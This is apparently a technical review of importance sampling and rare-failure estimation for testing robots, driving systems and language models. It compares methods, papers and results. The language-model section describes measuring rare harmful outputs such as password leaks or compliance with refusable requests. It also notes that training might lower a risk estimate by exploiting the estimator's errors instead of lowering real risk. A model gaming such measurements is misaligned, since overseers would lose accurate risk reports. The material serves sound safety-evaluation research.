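REASA requires the most knowledge from its operator, who supplies both the event and its rate. CeSoR's operator only lists the conditions that might matter, though a poorly chosen distribution family can still limit the sampler, as in the server task. Generative samplers use neural networks that can represent distributions of almost any shape, so the operator doesn't have to guess where the failures are.

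With each successive row, the search has more to find and is therefore likely to miss more. In every row, an operator still needs to know the natural distribution to compute importance weights.

### A hazard with two modes

Suppose a sideways push x follows a standard normal distribution, and a robot falls if x is above 3 or below −3.2. Pushes above 3 have probability 0.00135 and pushes below −3.2 have probability 0.00069, so the robot falls with probability 0.00204. An engineer who knows only that pushes above 3 cause falls samples from a normal distribution centred at 3 with variance 1.

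About three in ten billion samples from this proposal fall below −3.2, so a run of 10,000 samples will almost certainly miss the lower mode and give an estimate near 0.00135, which is a third too low. The standard error calculated from the samples is only 1.8%, and a second run with new random numbers gives nearly the same answer.

The estimator is technically unbiased. About one run in 350,000 contains a sample below −3.2, which has a weight of over a million and pushes the estimated failure probability above 100. These impossible estimates raise the average over many runs to the true value, 0.00204.

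| How the simulator draws 10,000 samples | Chance of missing the lower mode | True relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Natural distribution | 0.1% | 22% |
| Normal centred at 3 | 99.9997% | 29,000% |
| 90% centred at 3, 10% natural | 50% | 41% |
| Half centred at 3, half at −3.2 | practically zero | 2.0% |

The defensive mixture in the third row keeps every weight below 10, but its 1,000 natural samples contain only 0.69 lower failures on average. Half of all runs contain none and produce an estimate of about 0.00135. A single lower failure raises the estimate by 0.001, to about 0.00235. The mixture is less precise here than plain simulation, which draws ten times as many natural samples.

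The effective sample size can't reveal the missing mode, because it is calculated only from the weights of samples that the simulator drew. In the third row, it is about 1,300 whether or not a lower failure appears, because that failure would have a weight of 10, like most of the other natural samples. If the engineer applies the formula only to failures under the proposal centred at 3, the result is 2,300, which is high enough to suggest that nothing is wrong.

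If n natural samples contain no failure outside the known mode, then with 95% confidence the unseen modes have a total probability below about 3/n. For 1,000 samples, that limit is 0.003, more than twice the estimate.

Missing a mode can do more damage in training. Suppose the robot can lean, which adds an offset u to the push. If training never produces lower failures, every update moves u in the negative direction. At u = −1, the probability of an upper failure drops to 0.00003, but that of a lower failure rises to 0.0139. The robot now falls nearly seven times as often as before, even though the biased samples show a large improvement. However, lower failures are now common enough that a batch with 80 natural episodes, as in CeSoR, would contain at least one about two times in three.

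### When theory recommends the wrong proposal

Standard theory also supports the proposal centred at 3. Large deviations theory, which studies how very unlikely outcomes most probably come about, suggests centring the proposal on the most likely failure, which is here at 3. Exponential tilting can move the centre there. It multiplies the natural distribution by exp(θx) and rescales the result, which shifts the centre of a standard normal distribution to θ.

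Glasserman and Wang (1997) proved in *Counterexamples in importance sampling for large deviations probabilities* that this recipe can perform worse than plain simulation. In some of their examples, the variance falls more slowly than under plain simulation as the event becomes rarer. In others, it increases or is infinite. The examples generally allow the rare event to happen in more than one way, and the theory's leading-order approximation ignores the less likely ways.

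A variant of the robot example shows the mechanism. Let failure occur above c or below −kc, with k greater than 1, and centre the proposal at c. The lower mode then adds this amount to the variance of one weighted sample:

E_p[w · 1(x < −kc)] = exp(c²) · Φ(−(k − 1)c)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With c = 3 and k = 2, fewer than one failure in a million belongs to the lower mode, yet that mode adds about 10.9 to the variance, roughly 8,000 times the variance of plain simulation. At c = 4, failures are much rarer, but the added variance grows to about 281.

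In this variant, the huge variance hardly matters in practice because a typical run misses only a millionth of the failure probability. With the lower threshold at −3.2, a typical run misses a third of that probability. The variance is huge in both cases, so the engineer couldn't use it to judge how wrong a typical estimate is, even if they knew it exactly.

Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, point out that proposals with well-controlled relative variance are hard to construct, and study how estimates behave without them. An engineer who needs only the order of magnitude could accept an estimate of 0.00135 when the true probability is 0.00204. That tolerance is less useful in training, because the hazards that make up the missing third of the probability may need a different response from the agent.

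Glasserman and Wang's remedy gives explicit weight to the less likely paths. *Efficient Importance Sampling for Monte Carlo Evaluation of Exceedance Probabilities* (Chan and Lai, 2007) addresses the same problem with mixtures of tilted distributions. The last row of the table is a simple mixture of this kind, but it requires knowing where both modes are.

### Dominating points

Dominating points are a way to decide how many distributions a mixture needs and where to centre them. Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal variables. A set of failure points a₁, …, a_r dominates the failure region if every failure x satisfies

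aᵢ · (x − aᵢ) ≥ 0 for at least one i

Geometrically, x lies on or beyond the plane that passes through aᵢ at right angles to the line from the origin. If the failure region is known, an algorithm can find the points in sequence:

1. Take the failure point closest to the origin, which is the most likely failure.
2. Set aside every failure on or beyond its plane.
3. Repeat with the failures that remain, until none are left.

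The simulator then draws a share αᵢ of its samples from a normal distribution centred at each aᵢ. For a failure x that aᵢ dominates, the weight satisfies

w(x) ≤ exp(−aᵢ · x + ‖aᵢ‖²/2) / αᵢ ≤ exp(−‖aᵢ‖²/2) / αᵢ

No failure can therefore have a large weight. In the robot example, the dominating points are 3 and −3.2. If each gets half the samples, weights are at most 0.022 in the upper mode and 0.012 in the lower one.

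Nobody has a formula for the failure region of a learned driving system. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) warns that importance sampling for such black-box systems can underestimate the risk without any diagnostic detecting the error. Its method, Deep-PrAE, trains a neural network to classify conditions as failures or non-failures, and uses dominating points for the learned failure region. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) applies Deep-PrAE to tests that include driving algorithms.

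Deep-PrAE has what Arief and colleagues call a relaxed efficiency certificate, which covers estimates of bounds on the failure probability instead of the probability itself. An upper bound is a sensible target because the probability of any region that contains every failure is at least the failure probability. But the learned region has to contain every failure for this to hold. If the classifier's training data include no lower failures, it may label the whole lower area as safe, and the most likely failure there will then never become a dominating point.

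### Flow-based generators

In *Multimodal Safety-Critical Scenarios Generation for Decision-Making Algorithms Evaluation*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2020) discourage the search from staying in one mode. Their generator is a normalising flow, a neural network that turns simple random noise into complex samples through reversible steps. Because the steps are reversible, the program can calculate the exact probability density g(x) of any scenario x, which is needed to compute the scenario's importance weight.

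A separate sampler looks for scenarios to train the generator on. It moves each candidate in the direction that increases

exploration value = risk(x) − γ · g(x)

The constant γ sets the strength of the penalty. Once the generator has learned one cluster of dangerous scenarios, g(x) is high there, and the sampler moves elsewhere. The program estimates the direction by trying small random changes, so it can treat the driving system as a black box.

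In a test with four known modes, a sampler guided only by risk collapsed towards one of them. A second sampler, which used a statistical model's uncertainty to explore, spread its samples unevenly and covered unimportant areas. Ding and colleagues' sampler covered all four modes. The result is encouraging, but the test was easy because the risk score was smooth and the space had few dimensions.

They also applied the method to a simulated junction. Four numbers set a cyclist's starting position and velocity, and the risk score rises as the cyclist gets closer to a car. A second flow, trained on recorded traffic, estimated p(x), the probability density of scenario x in real traffic. The generator learned from scenarios weighted by risk(x) + βp(x), where β is another constant. With the βp(x) term, the generator stopped producing cyclists who rode in the opposite direction to real ones.

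This sum differs from the lowest-variance proposal, which multiplies natural probability by loss. The sum gives a high weight to a very dangerous scenario that never happens, and it can do the same for a harmless scenario that is common. The generator is therefore better suited to producing varied tests than to estimating how often a car would crash. An engineer could use it as a proposal, with weights p/g, if its density covered every relevant failure.

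### Tilting a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates data by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, use one to search for failures in vehicles and control systems. Their model learns a joint distribution p_θ(x, y) of input signals x, such as throttle and brake, and the resulting behaviour y. The search then samples from

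q(x, y) ∝ p_θ(x, y) · exp(βS(x, y))

The score S predicts how close the behaviour is to failure, and β controls how strongly the search favours high scores. After an initial batch of simulations, DiffTilt

1. trains a neural network to predict the score from the results so far,
2. generates candidates, using the score's gradient to steer each denoising step,
3. picks one candidate, with a preference for high scores, and runs its input in the real simulator, and
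4. stops if the system fails, or adds the result to the data and repeats.

The diffusion model can be inaccurate without producing false alarms, because the simulator checks every failure.

Let P be the failure probability under the diffusion model, and let M_F and M_N be the average of exp(βS) over failures and non-failures. The share of failures after tilting is

P · M_F / (P · M_F + (1 − P) · M_N)

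Tilting therefore makes failures more common exactly when M_F is larger than M_N. Khandait and colleagues prove that this holds if failures tend to score higher than non-failures, even when the scores overlap.

That condition concerns failures as a whole, so it can hold even when tilting makes one failure mode rarer. In the robot example, suppose βS is 7 for upper failures and 0 for everything else, including lower failures. Tilting raises upper failures from 0.135% to about 60% of samples, and the theorem's condition holds. But lower failures become about 2.5 times rarer than under natural sampling, because upper failures now make up most of the samples.

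The comparison method, FReaK, searches with a linear approximation of the system. The table shows selected results from ten runs per task. DiffTilt's diffusion model had 4,000 training examples. The average number of simulations includes only successful runs.

| Task | FReaK, successes | FReaK, simulations | DiffTilt, successes | DiffTilt, simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine speed exceeds a limit | 10 | 2.1 | 10 | 10.6 |
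| First gear disengages too soon | 10 | 8.7 | 0 | – |
| Any two of five cars get too close | 10 | 110.5 | 10 | 18.1 |
| Last two cars fail to keep apart for 5 s | 10 | 176.7 | 3 | 25.3 |
| Tractor-trailer reaches a tight target | 1 | 133 | 10 | 30.9 |
| Tractor-trailer parks in a wide space | 10 | 26.8 | 10 | 56.3 |

In the tractor-trailer tasks, "failure" means reaching the target, which is a convenient way to create a rare event. DiffTilt could use a detailed score of progress towards the target, while FReaK could only use the formal definition of success, so the comparison tests the score as well as the sampler. The simulation counts leave out the training examples, although one diffusion model can serve many tasks on the same system.

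In the gear tasks, a gear is either engaged or not, so many different inputs get the same score and the gradient gives no direction. DiffTilt then falls back on the unguided diffusion model. It failed in every run on two of the four tasks.

Khandait and colleagues interpret tilting as importance sampling, but DiffTilt stops at the first failure and doesn't estimate a failure probability. Their experiments therefore don't test whether it finds every mode. They also warn that a large β magnifies the diffusion model's errors in high-scoring regions. Those errors would affect importance weights, which depend on accurate natural probabilities.

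### Finding modes before fitting them

*Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (Lorek, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) separates the search for failures from the fitting of the proposal. Both stages use a mixture of typically 16 normal distributions, each with its own centre and spread.

The search raises its threshold over successive rounds, as the cross-entropy method does, but does not use importance weights. Each round draws 25,000 samples and keeps roughly the highest-scoring fifth. Omitting the weights does not bias the final estimate, because the search only has to place samples near the failures. The second stage draws from the resulting mixture and uses importance weights to fit the final proposal.

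The fit includes a safeguard against proposals that are too narrow. If the natural distribution is normal with covariance matrix Σ, every component of the mixture must satisfy

Σ_k ≻ ½Σ

Lorek and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate has finite variance if the proposal's variance exceeds half the natural variance in every direction. This condition excludes Beh and colleagues' narrow proposal, whose variance is about 0.05. But a proposal can meet the condition without covering every mode. The one centred at 3 in the robot example has variance 1 and misses the lower mode in practically every run.

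The variance can also be finite but too large for the estimate to be useful. On a 100-dimensional problem with a true probability of 0.00023, one method that satisfied the rule but skipped the separate search gave estimates between 0.000000002 and 0.00078 over 20 runs.

The clearest two-mode test has two circular failure regions on opposite sides of the origin, with a total probability of 4.8 in a million. The table gives the relative standard error of estimates from 100,000 samples, measured over 20 runs.

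| Method | Relative standard error |
|---|---|
| Adaptive multilevel splitting | 134% |
| Defensive mixture, 10% natural | 7.5% |
| Constrained mixture, no separate search | 1.8% |
| Separate search, then constrained fit | 0.72% |
| The same, refined with a flow | 0.40% |

Without the constraint, the search produced a proposal that failed in all 20 runs. The flow gave the best result, although the finite-variance proof doesn't cover it. The paper lists an error of 0.4% for plain simulation, which can't be right, because 100,000 natural samples give a relative error of about 144% at this failure probability, and 16 of the 20 plain runs found no failure.

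For some of these methods, including the defensive mixture, the 20 runs reuse one fitted proposal, so they measure how consistent its estimates are but not how often a new search would find both modes. Several of the high-dimensional problems are also poor tests of mode-finding. One uses a linear function, and another replaces an image-recognition network with a linear approximation, so in both cases the failures form a single connected region.

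In a separate experiment, Lorek and colleagues tested mode-finding on a function with three peaks, one of which is narrow and hard to reach from the origin. They started 1,000 searches from natural samples, and each search moved only uphill. 499 searches ended at one easy peak, 501 at the other and none at the narrow one. The mixture search placed components on all three peaks whether it used 6, 16 or 18 of them.

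This is good evidence that repeated local searches can miss a mode every time, but weaker evidence for the mixture search. The hidden peak is almost three times as high as the other two, which favors a method that keeps the highest-scoring samples. A narrow, lower peak would be a harder test, and Lorek and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss modes.

### Hazards the simulator can't produce

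All of these remedies require a simulator that can produce the failure. If the robot's simulator never produced pushes below −3, every sampling method in the robot example, including plain simulation, would converge to about 0.00135. Their agreement would look like confirmation, even though none of them could sample those pushes.

A long simulation run under the natural distribution can reveal a failure mode that the proposal misses, but not a hazard that the simulator lacks. For example, O'Kelly and colleagues' large run without importance sampling could show that a cross-entropy estimate was too low, but not whether real drivers do things that the simulated ones never do.

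A learned generator can also have gaps. With 500 training examples, DiffTilt never reached the tight tractor-trailer target, but it succeeded in every run with 4,000. The simulator was the same, so the smaller dataset had left the generator unable to propose the right manoeuvres. Even with 4,000 examples, DiffTilt never made a car exceed 120 mph within 20 seconds, whereas FReaK did so every time. Khandait and colleagues note that most tools fail on this task when the throttle and brake signals have to be smooth curves, so the input format may have prevented DiffTilt from producing this failure.

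Randomness outside the context is a less serious gap than a hazard missing from the simulator. If the simulator includes black ice but the sampler can't control it, ice still occurs at its natural rate, and a long enough run will include it. No proposal or importance weight can add ice to a simulator that lacks it, so an engineer has to learn about it from accident reports or road tests and add it.

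## Do these methods work for rare failures of language models?

Testing a language model for rare failures doesn't require simulating roads or weather, because running the model produces the behaviour itself. Importance sampling has worked for estimating how often small models produce certain rare outputs. There is less evidence about training models to avoid such failures, and the one training method covered here uses extrapolation rather than importance sampling.

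### What changes with text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program usually draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. A rare failure can therefore come from an unusual prompt or from an unlikely series of draws after an ordinary prompt.

The model computes the exact natural distribution p for its sampled outputs, which is an advantage over driving, where engineers have to estimate p. For prompts, however, p depends on what users will type, which nobody knows precisely.

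The space of possible texts is also discrete, so a sampler can't change a word by a small amount the way it can make a gust of wind slightly stronger. The space is enormous too. GPT-2 Small, an older model with about 120 million parameters, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token outputs.

If the sampler changes the token probabilities from p to q, an output y₁, …, y_L after prompt x has the weight

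w(y) = ∏ p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This is the same kind of product as in the gust example, so the weights can become unstable as outputs get longer.

### Rare outputs from random prompts

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often language models would output a given target token as the next token after a random prompt. The models always chose the highest-scoring token, so only the prompt was random. Wu and Hilton drew each prompt's tokens independently from one of eight distributions, such as English words or Python code. They measured the true probabilities, which lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, with about 4.3 billion prompts per distribution. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

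Their two importance-sampling methods favour prompts that raise the target's score. One uses the same kind of exponential tilting as DiffTilt and samples with a random walk that replaces one token of the prompt at a time. The other gives each position in the prompt its own altered distribution, based on how much each token raises the score on average. This is simpler but ignores effects that depend on combinations of tokens, such as when the target appears only if the last two tokens match.

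Two other methods extrapolate from ordinary prompts and don't need the target to appear. One fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits the network's final internal signals into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so about 65,000 runs give 4.3 billion artificial samples. QLD treats the two parts as independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

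The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. For a true probability P and an estimate P̂, the loss is P/P̂ − ln(P/P̂) − 1. The first column of results comes from always giving the best constant estimate.

| Model | Constant | Bell curve | QLD | Separate positions | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
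| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best at every model size. The random walk did better on the larger models, probably because their outputs depend more on combinations of tokens. But even the best estimates were rough. A loss of about 1.5 corresponds to an estimate that is 3.9 times too low or 11 times too high.

The comparison also makes methods that find no examples of the rare event look better than they are. Importance sampling often returned an estimate of zero, for which the loss is infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They propose a loss that stays finite at zero and a version of multilevel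 splitting that works on the network's internal signals instead of prompts. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate. Splitting can also be biased because it samples from a fitted distribution of the internal signals rather than the real one.

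Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation could prove useful. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its prompt, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. A search would not find a prompt that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating hashes as random.

Wu and Hilton also suggest, but didn't test, training models to lower such estimates. If an estimate is a differentiable function of the model's parameters, gradient descent can lower it. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding prompts that trigger the failure and training on them, which is essentially adversarial training. With extrapolation, training could lower the estimated probability without anyone finding such a prompt. However, it might do so by exploiting errors in the estimate, for example by making the two parts in QLD less independent, and leave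 the real probability unchanged.

### Rare outputs from a fixed prompt

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, keep the prompt fixed and study the model's random token choices. Their proposal distribution is a copy of the model, adjusted to make the event common, with a penalty for moving too far from the original's token probabilities. They don't change the original model, so this work too concerns only estimation.

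Making the event common isn't enough. Let r be the share of the copy's outputs that contain the event, and let D be the variance of the weights on those outputs, divided by the square of their mean. The variance of one weighted sample, relative to the squared event probability, is

(1 − r)/r + D/r

Suppose the original model can produce the event with two equally likely wordings, and the copy produces the event in half of its outputs but uses the first wording in 99% of those cases. D is then about 24 and the relative variance is about 50. A copy that produced the event in only 5% of its outputs, but used both wordings equally, would have a relative variance of 19.

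Yang and colleagues call the neglect of the second wording under-coverage. Outputs with that wording have weights about a hundred times as large as those with the first, and a run of 128 samples has about an even chance of containing none of them. This is much like the lower failure mode in the robot example.

The researchers tested the method on 319 events with GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, a model with about 2.6 billion parameters. Most events were the appearance of a chosen token anywhere in the output. For these, they could get precise reference values by adding up the probability the model gave the token at each step until it first appeared, without having to wait for the model to produce it.

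The table shows the number of samples needed for GPT-2 Small so that 95% of estimates fall within a factor of ten of the reference value. The last column is the compute used by plain simulation divided by the compute used by the new method, including preparation of the copy. Each single-token row is an average over ten events.

| Event | Output length | Probability | Plain samples | Weighted samples | Cost ratio |
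|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three words in order | 10 tokens | 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| Three words in order | 10 tokens | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
| Three words in any order | 10 tokens | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 800,000 | 4,096 | 11 |
| One token | 10 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 |
| One token | 50 tokens | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 |

The method is more efficient than plain simulation only for very rare events. For the most common event in the table, plain simulation was about 60 times as efficient. Three words in any order were harder than three in a fixed order, as expected, since the copy has to cover six orderings. Gemma-2 needed about four times as many samples as GPT-2 Small for single tokens in ten-token outputs.

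With only 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for GPT-2 Small events rarer than one in ten million typically fell within a factor of 15 of the true probability. This accuracy is useful for distinguishing a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-billion risk, but not for detecting that a change to the model has halved the risk.

Yang and colleagues' two main versions of the cross-entropy method gave no measurable gain over plain simulation on the 50-token events. A version with importance weights, which is closer to the classical method, hardly made its targets more common even in ten-token outputs. One token with a natural probability of 1.8 in a million appeared once in 64,000 samples.

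These events are stand-ins for real failures, and the researchers had a signal that guided the search directly towards each one. In a preliminary test, errors grew when the signal matched the event less closely. An agent that deletes an important database after a long series of actions would be a much harder case, because nobody has an equally good signal for it or a precise reference value for checking the estimate.

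### Extrapolating from near-failures

Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a chat model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts would probably include none of these, but a deployment with ten billion would include about a hundred. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give this example in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* and warn that importance sampling could itself be dangerous here, because it deliberately produces many severe failures.

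They start from a method that Jones and colleagues proposed in 2025, based on extreme value theory. Each test prompt receives a risk score that measures how close the model came to failing. For a failure with probability p_f after a given prompt, the score is −log(−log p_f), which spreads out very small probabilities. The method assumes that the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score τ falls along a straight line at the high end:

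log(share above τ) ≈ aτ + b

The method fits the line to the highest scores, usually the top ten, and extends it to rarer prompts, so it can forecast failures even if none occurred in the test. Suppose the fitted line puts one prompt in 100 above −2.5 and one in 1,000 above −2, a score that corresponds to a failure probability of 0.06%. The score rises by 0.5 for each further factor of ten, so one prompt in 100,000 should score above −1, a failure probability of 6.6%, and one in ten million above 0, or 37%.

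Importance sampling needs a way to reach failures, but if it covers all of them and uses correct weights, it requires no assumption about the shape of the tail. Extrapolation needs no such search, but it depends entirely on the tail having the assumed shape. Both can miss a separate kind of failure, because the sampler may never draw it and a line through the highest risk scores may describe only the other prompts. The two methods also estimate different things here. Importance sampling estimates how often a failure occurs, while Schwarzer and Niekum forecast how risky the worst prompt will be. Wu and Hilton's results don't show which approach is better, because their extrapolation methods use the network's scores and internal signals instead of such a line.

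Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast error into three main parts. Random noise from the small sample of high scores usually makes the forecast too high. Curvature in the tail can push it either way. The third part arises when the test lacks a rare, high-risk kind of prompt, and it makes the forecast too low. For real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the risk that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

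### Training for a predictable tail

Safety training can reduce risk without making the forecast more reliable. Suppose the forecast for the worst risk score is 10 and the true value is 30. Training that halves every score lowers these to 5 and 15 but leaves the shape of the tail unchanged, so the forecast is still three times too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to make the forecast accurate. At each step, they

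1. split the training prompts at random into a small test set and a large set that stands for deployment,
2. forecast the highest scores in the large set from the small one, and
3. adjust the model's parameters to reduce the squared forecast error.

Training could also improve a model's forecast by making the model more dangerous. In one run without a safeguard, the forecast error fell while the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore uses a score's gradient only when following it would lower that score. Another term in the objective preserves ordinary behaviour.

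They tested this on a language model told to keep a password secret, and on an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps. In both tasks, a rare, dangerous kind of case was usually missing from the small set. The table shows the factor by which the squared forecast error fell on new passwords or grids. Calibration corrects the forecasts afterwards without changing the model.

| Method | Password | Grid |
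|---|---|---|
| Calibration only | below 6 | 6 |
| Training to lower risk | below 6 | 15 |
| Training to lower risk, with calibration | below 6 | 26 |
| Training for accurate forecasts | 60 | 14 |
| Training for accurate forecasts, with calibration | 75 | 52 |

On the grid, the new training improved forecasts more than ordinary return maximisation only after calibration was added to both. It did reduce the agent's worst regret by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.6 for return maximisation. On the password task, both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, leaving a risk so small that even a very inaccurate forecast would do no practical harm.

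A version of the training that changes the model as little as possible is therefore a better test of whether forecasts can become useful. It cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 on a harder password task and 3.2 on the toxic prompts, where forecasts improved for 33 of 40 held-out sets. In earlier runs on the toxic prompts, both the main method and ordinary safety training ruined the model's replies because the term meant to preserve them applied at the wrong token.

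The risk score on the password task covers only the first token of the reply, so a model could lower its score by leaking the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each version of a four-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, while the version trained for accurate forecasts and the version trained to lower risk leaked it in none.

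These training results don't show that a model can learn to avoid dangers missing from its training data. The large sets used in training usually contained the rare prompts, even though most of the small test sets did not. The method also needs risk scores for all of those prompts, so its main use is to make later forecasts from small tests more reliable.

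## Does training on sampled hazards protect against catastrophes never simulated?

Schwarzer and Niekum's training sets usually contained the rare prompts that the training was meant to prepare for. Most of the driving and robot experiments also tested agents on the kinds of hazard they had trained on. Sampling and reweighting can't help with a catastrophe that no simulator produced, so the agent depends on whatever it learned from other situations.

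### The limit of reweighting

Let Z be the set of conditions that the simulator can't produce. A policy's expected return then has two parts:

E_p[R] = E_p[R · 1(x ∉ Z)] + E_p[R · 1(x ∈ Z)]

Weighted training estimates only the first part, because q(x) is zero throughout Z.

More simulation or a better algorithm can't recover the second part. Suppose a simulator has no standing water on its roads. In one world, every flooded road is shallow enough to drive through, while in another the water sweeps cars away. If the two worlds are otherwise identical, so are their simulated episodes, and any algorithm that learns only from these episodes will treat a flooded road the same way in both. If the car drives on, it will be wrecked in the second world.

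A neural network produces an output for any input, so the car will still act when it reaches the water. How it acts depends on generalisation, the way a trained network responds to inputs that were not in its training data. Liu and Feng treat improving generalisation and reasoning as one approach to rare events, and training on more of them as another. They observe that people learn to drive in under 100 hours, and think large language and vision models might supply some of the missing knowledge.

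Unsimulated hazards also limit how much further training on simulated hazards can reduce the total failure rate. Suppose simulated hazards cause a car to fail on one trip in a million. The car meets an unsimulated hazard on ten trips in a million and fails on half of those, so its total failure rate is six in a million. Making it ten times safer against the simulated hazards lowers the total only to 5.1 in a million.

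### Four ways a hazard can be new

| What is new | Example | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| The value of a known hazard | A child runs out closer to the car than in any training episode | A response that adjusts smoothly |
| The combination of known hazards | Traffic lights fail across a whole city | Responses that still work together |
| The kind of hazard | Floodwater, for a car trained only on dangerous road users | A general response to unfamiliar danger |
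| The physics | Tyres grip less than in the simulator | Enough margin to absorb the error |

The boundaries between kinds of hazard depend on how the designer describes the world. For a car trained on pedestrians, a cyclist may be a new kind of hazard or just a faster obstacle.

### Known dangers in new places

A new value or arrangement of a known hazard should be the easiest case. Rajeswaran and colleagues' one-legged hopper coped with a broad range of torso masses after training on a single mass. But Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) found in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* that agents can fail even when only the layout changes.

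In one experiment, agents had to cross a five-by-five grid to reach a goal without stepping on a square of lava. The rules were the same in every grid, and the training and test layouts came from the same distribution. After training on 1,000 layouts, a deep Q-network still stepped on the lava in some new ones.

Averaging the value estimates of nine separately trained networks significantly reduced these failures, and so did adding a classifier that learned which actions led to lava and blocked them. But with more than 100 training layouts, agents with the classifier reached the goal less often than the plain network did, possibly because the classifier also blocked safe moves.

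Averaging didn't significantly help in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to jump over lava. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because the fatal action comes several steps before the landing. Disagreement among five agents' value estimates helped predict a fall one step ahead, at least when the agents had trained on few levels. Kenton and colleagues suggest using such warnings to call for human help, but in this game a one-step warning comes when the agent is already in mid-air and can't avoid the lava.

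These failures come from having too few examples, and adding more examples can help. Kenton and colleagues cite an earlier study in which agents generalised perfectly after training on 10,000 similar grids. Oversampling should therefore be most useful here if it produces many different versions of a hazard instead of repeating a few.

### Known dangers in new combinations

How a simulator draws hazards determines whether it covers combinations of them. If it allows only one hazard per episode, agents never train on two together. If it draws each of ten hazards independently with probability 0.1, about 26% of episodes contain at least two, and any particular pair appears in 1%.

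The weights can still be wrong, because real hazards often share a cause. If two hazards each have a natural probability of 0.001, an operator who assumes they are independent would estimate the probability of both occurring together at one in a million. If a storm usually causes both, the true probability could be hundreds of times higher, and the weights would give the pair almost no influence on the training objective.

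A power cut in December 2025 showed how a familiar hazard can cause trouble when it occurs at a new scale. The outage affected nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops and handled more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding, and so many asked at once that replies were delayed. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

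Asking for help is a sensible precaution for one car, but help is delayed when too many cars ask at once. Suppose staff can answer 10 requests a minute and the fleet sends 12. The backlog grows by two requests a minute, so after an hour a new request waits 12 minutes. A simulator that runs one car at a time would never produce this delay, even if it included every dark traffic light in the city.

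A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, points out that some of the taxis were blocking each other. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), the engineer Philip Koopman argues that regulators should now require proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could combine dark traffic lights with blocked roads and failed communications, so testing each separately wouldn't be enough.

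### What does a coverage test measure?

A small experiment by He and colleagues is weaker evidence about new kinds of hazard than it first appears. They trained a network to sort points on a plane into two classes. A simple rule classifies ordinary points correctly but fails in ten small "critical" regions near the class boundary.

The experiment compared two training sets. Both had 10 critical and 100 ordinary examples per batch, but the examples came from different numbers of regions. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs.

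| Training set | Critical regions | Ordinary regions | Accuracy on nine critical regions | Accuracy on ordinary points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 45.4% | 92.4% |
| B | 10 | 1 | 77.2% | 70.8% |

The fourth column covers the nine critical regions missing from set A. The network trained on A did no better than guessing in those regions, even as its training error approached zero. Repeating examples from one kind of hazard therefore didn't teach it about the others.

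Set B included all nine regions, so its higher score measures the benefit of covering them in training and isn't evidence of transfer to unseen hazards. He et al. also state this limit. Set B's lower accuracy on ordinary points probably comes from having only one ordinary region to learn from.

The failure of set A doesn't prove transfer is impossible either. The labels alternate between critical regions, so the right answer in one is a poor predictor of the right answer in the next. Real hazards may have more in common, since braking helps with many of them. To test transfer, one could train an agent on nine regions and measure its accuracy on the tenth, ideally using some problems where the regions share a rule and others where they don't.

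### Training against one kind of attack

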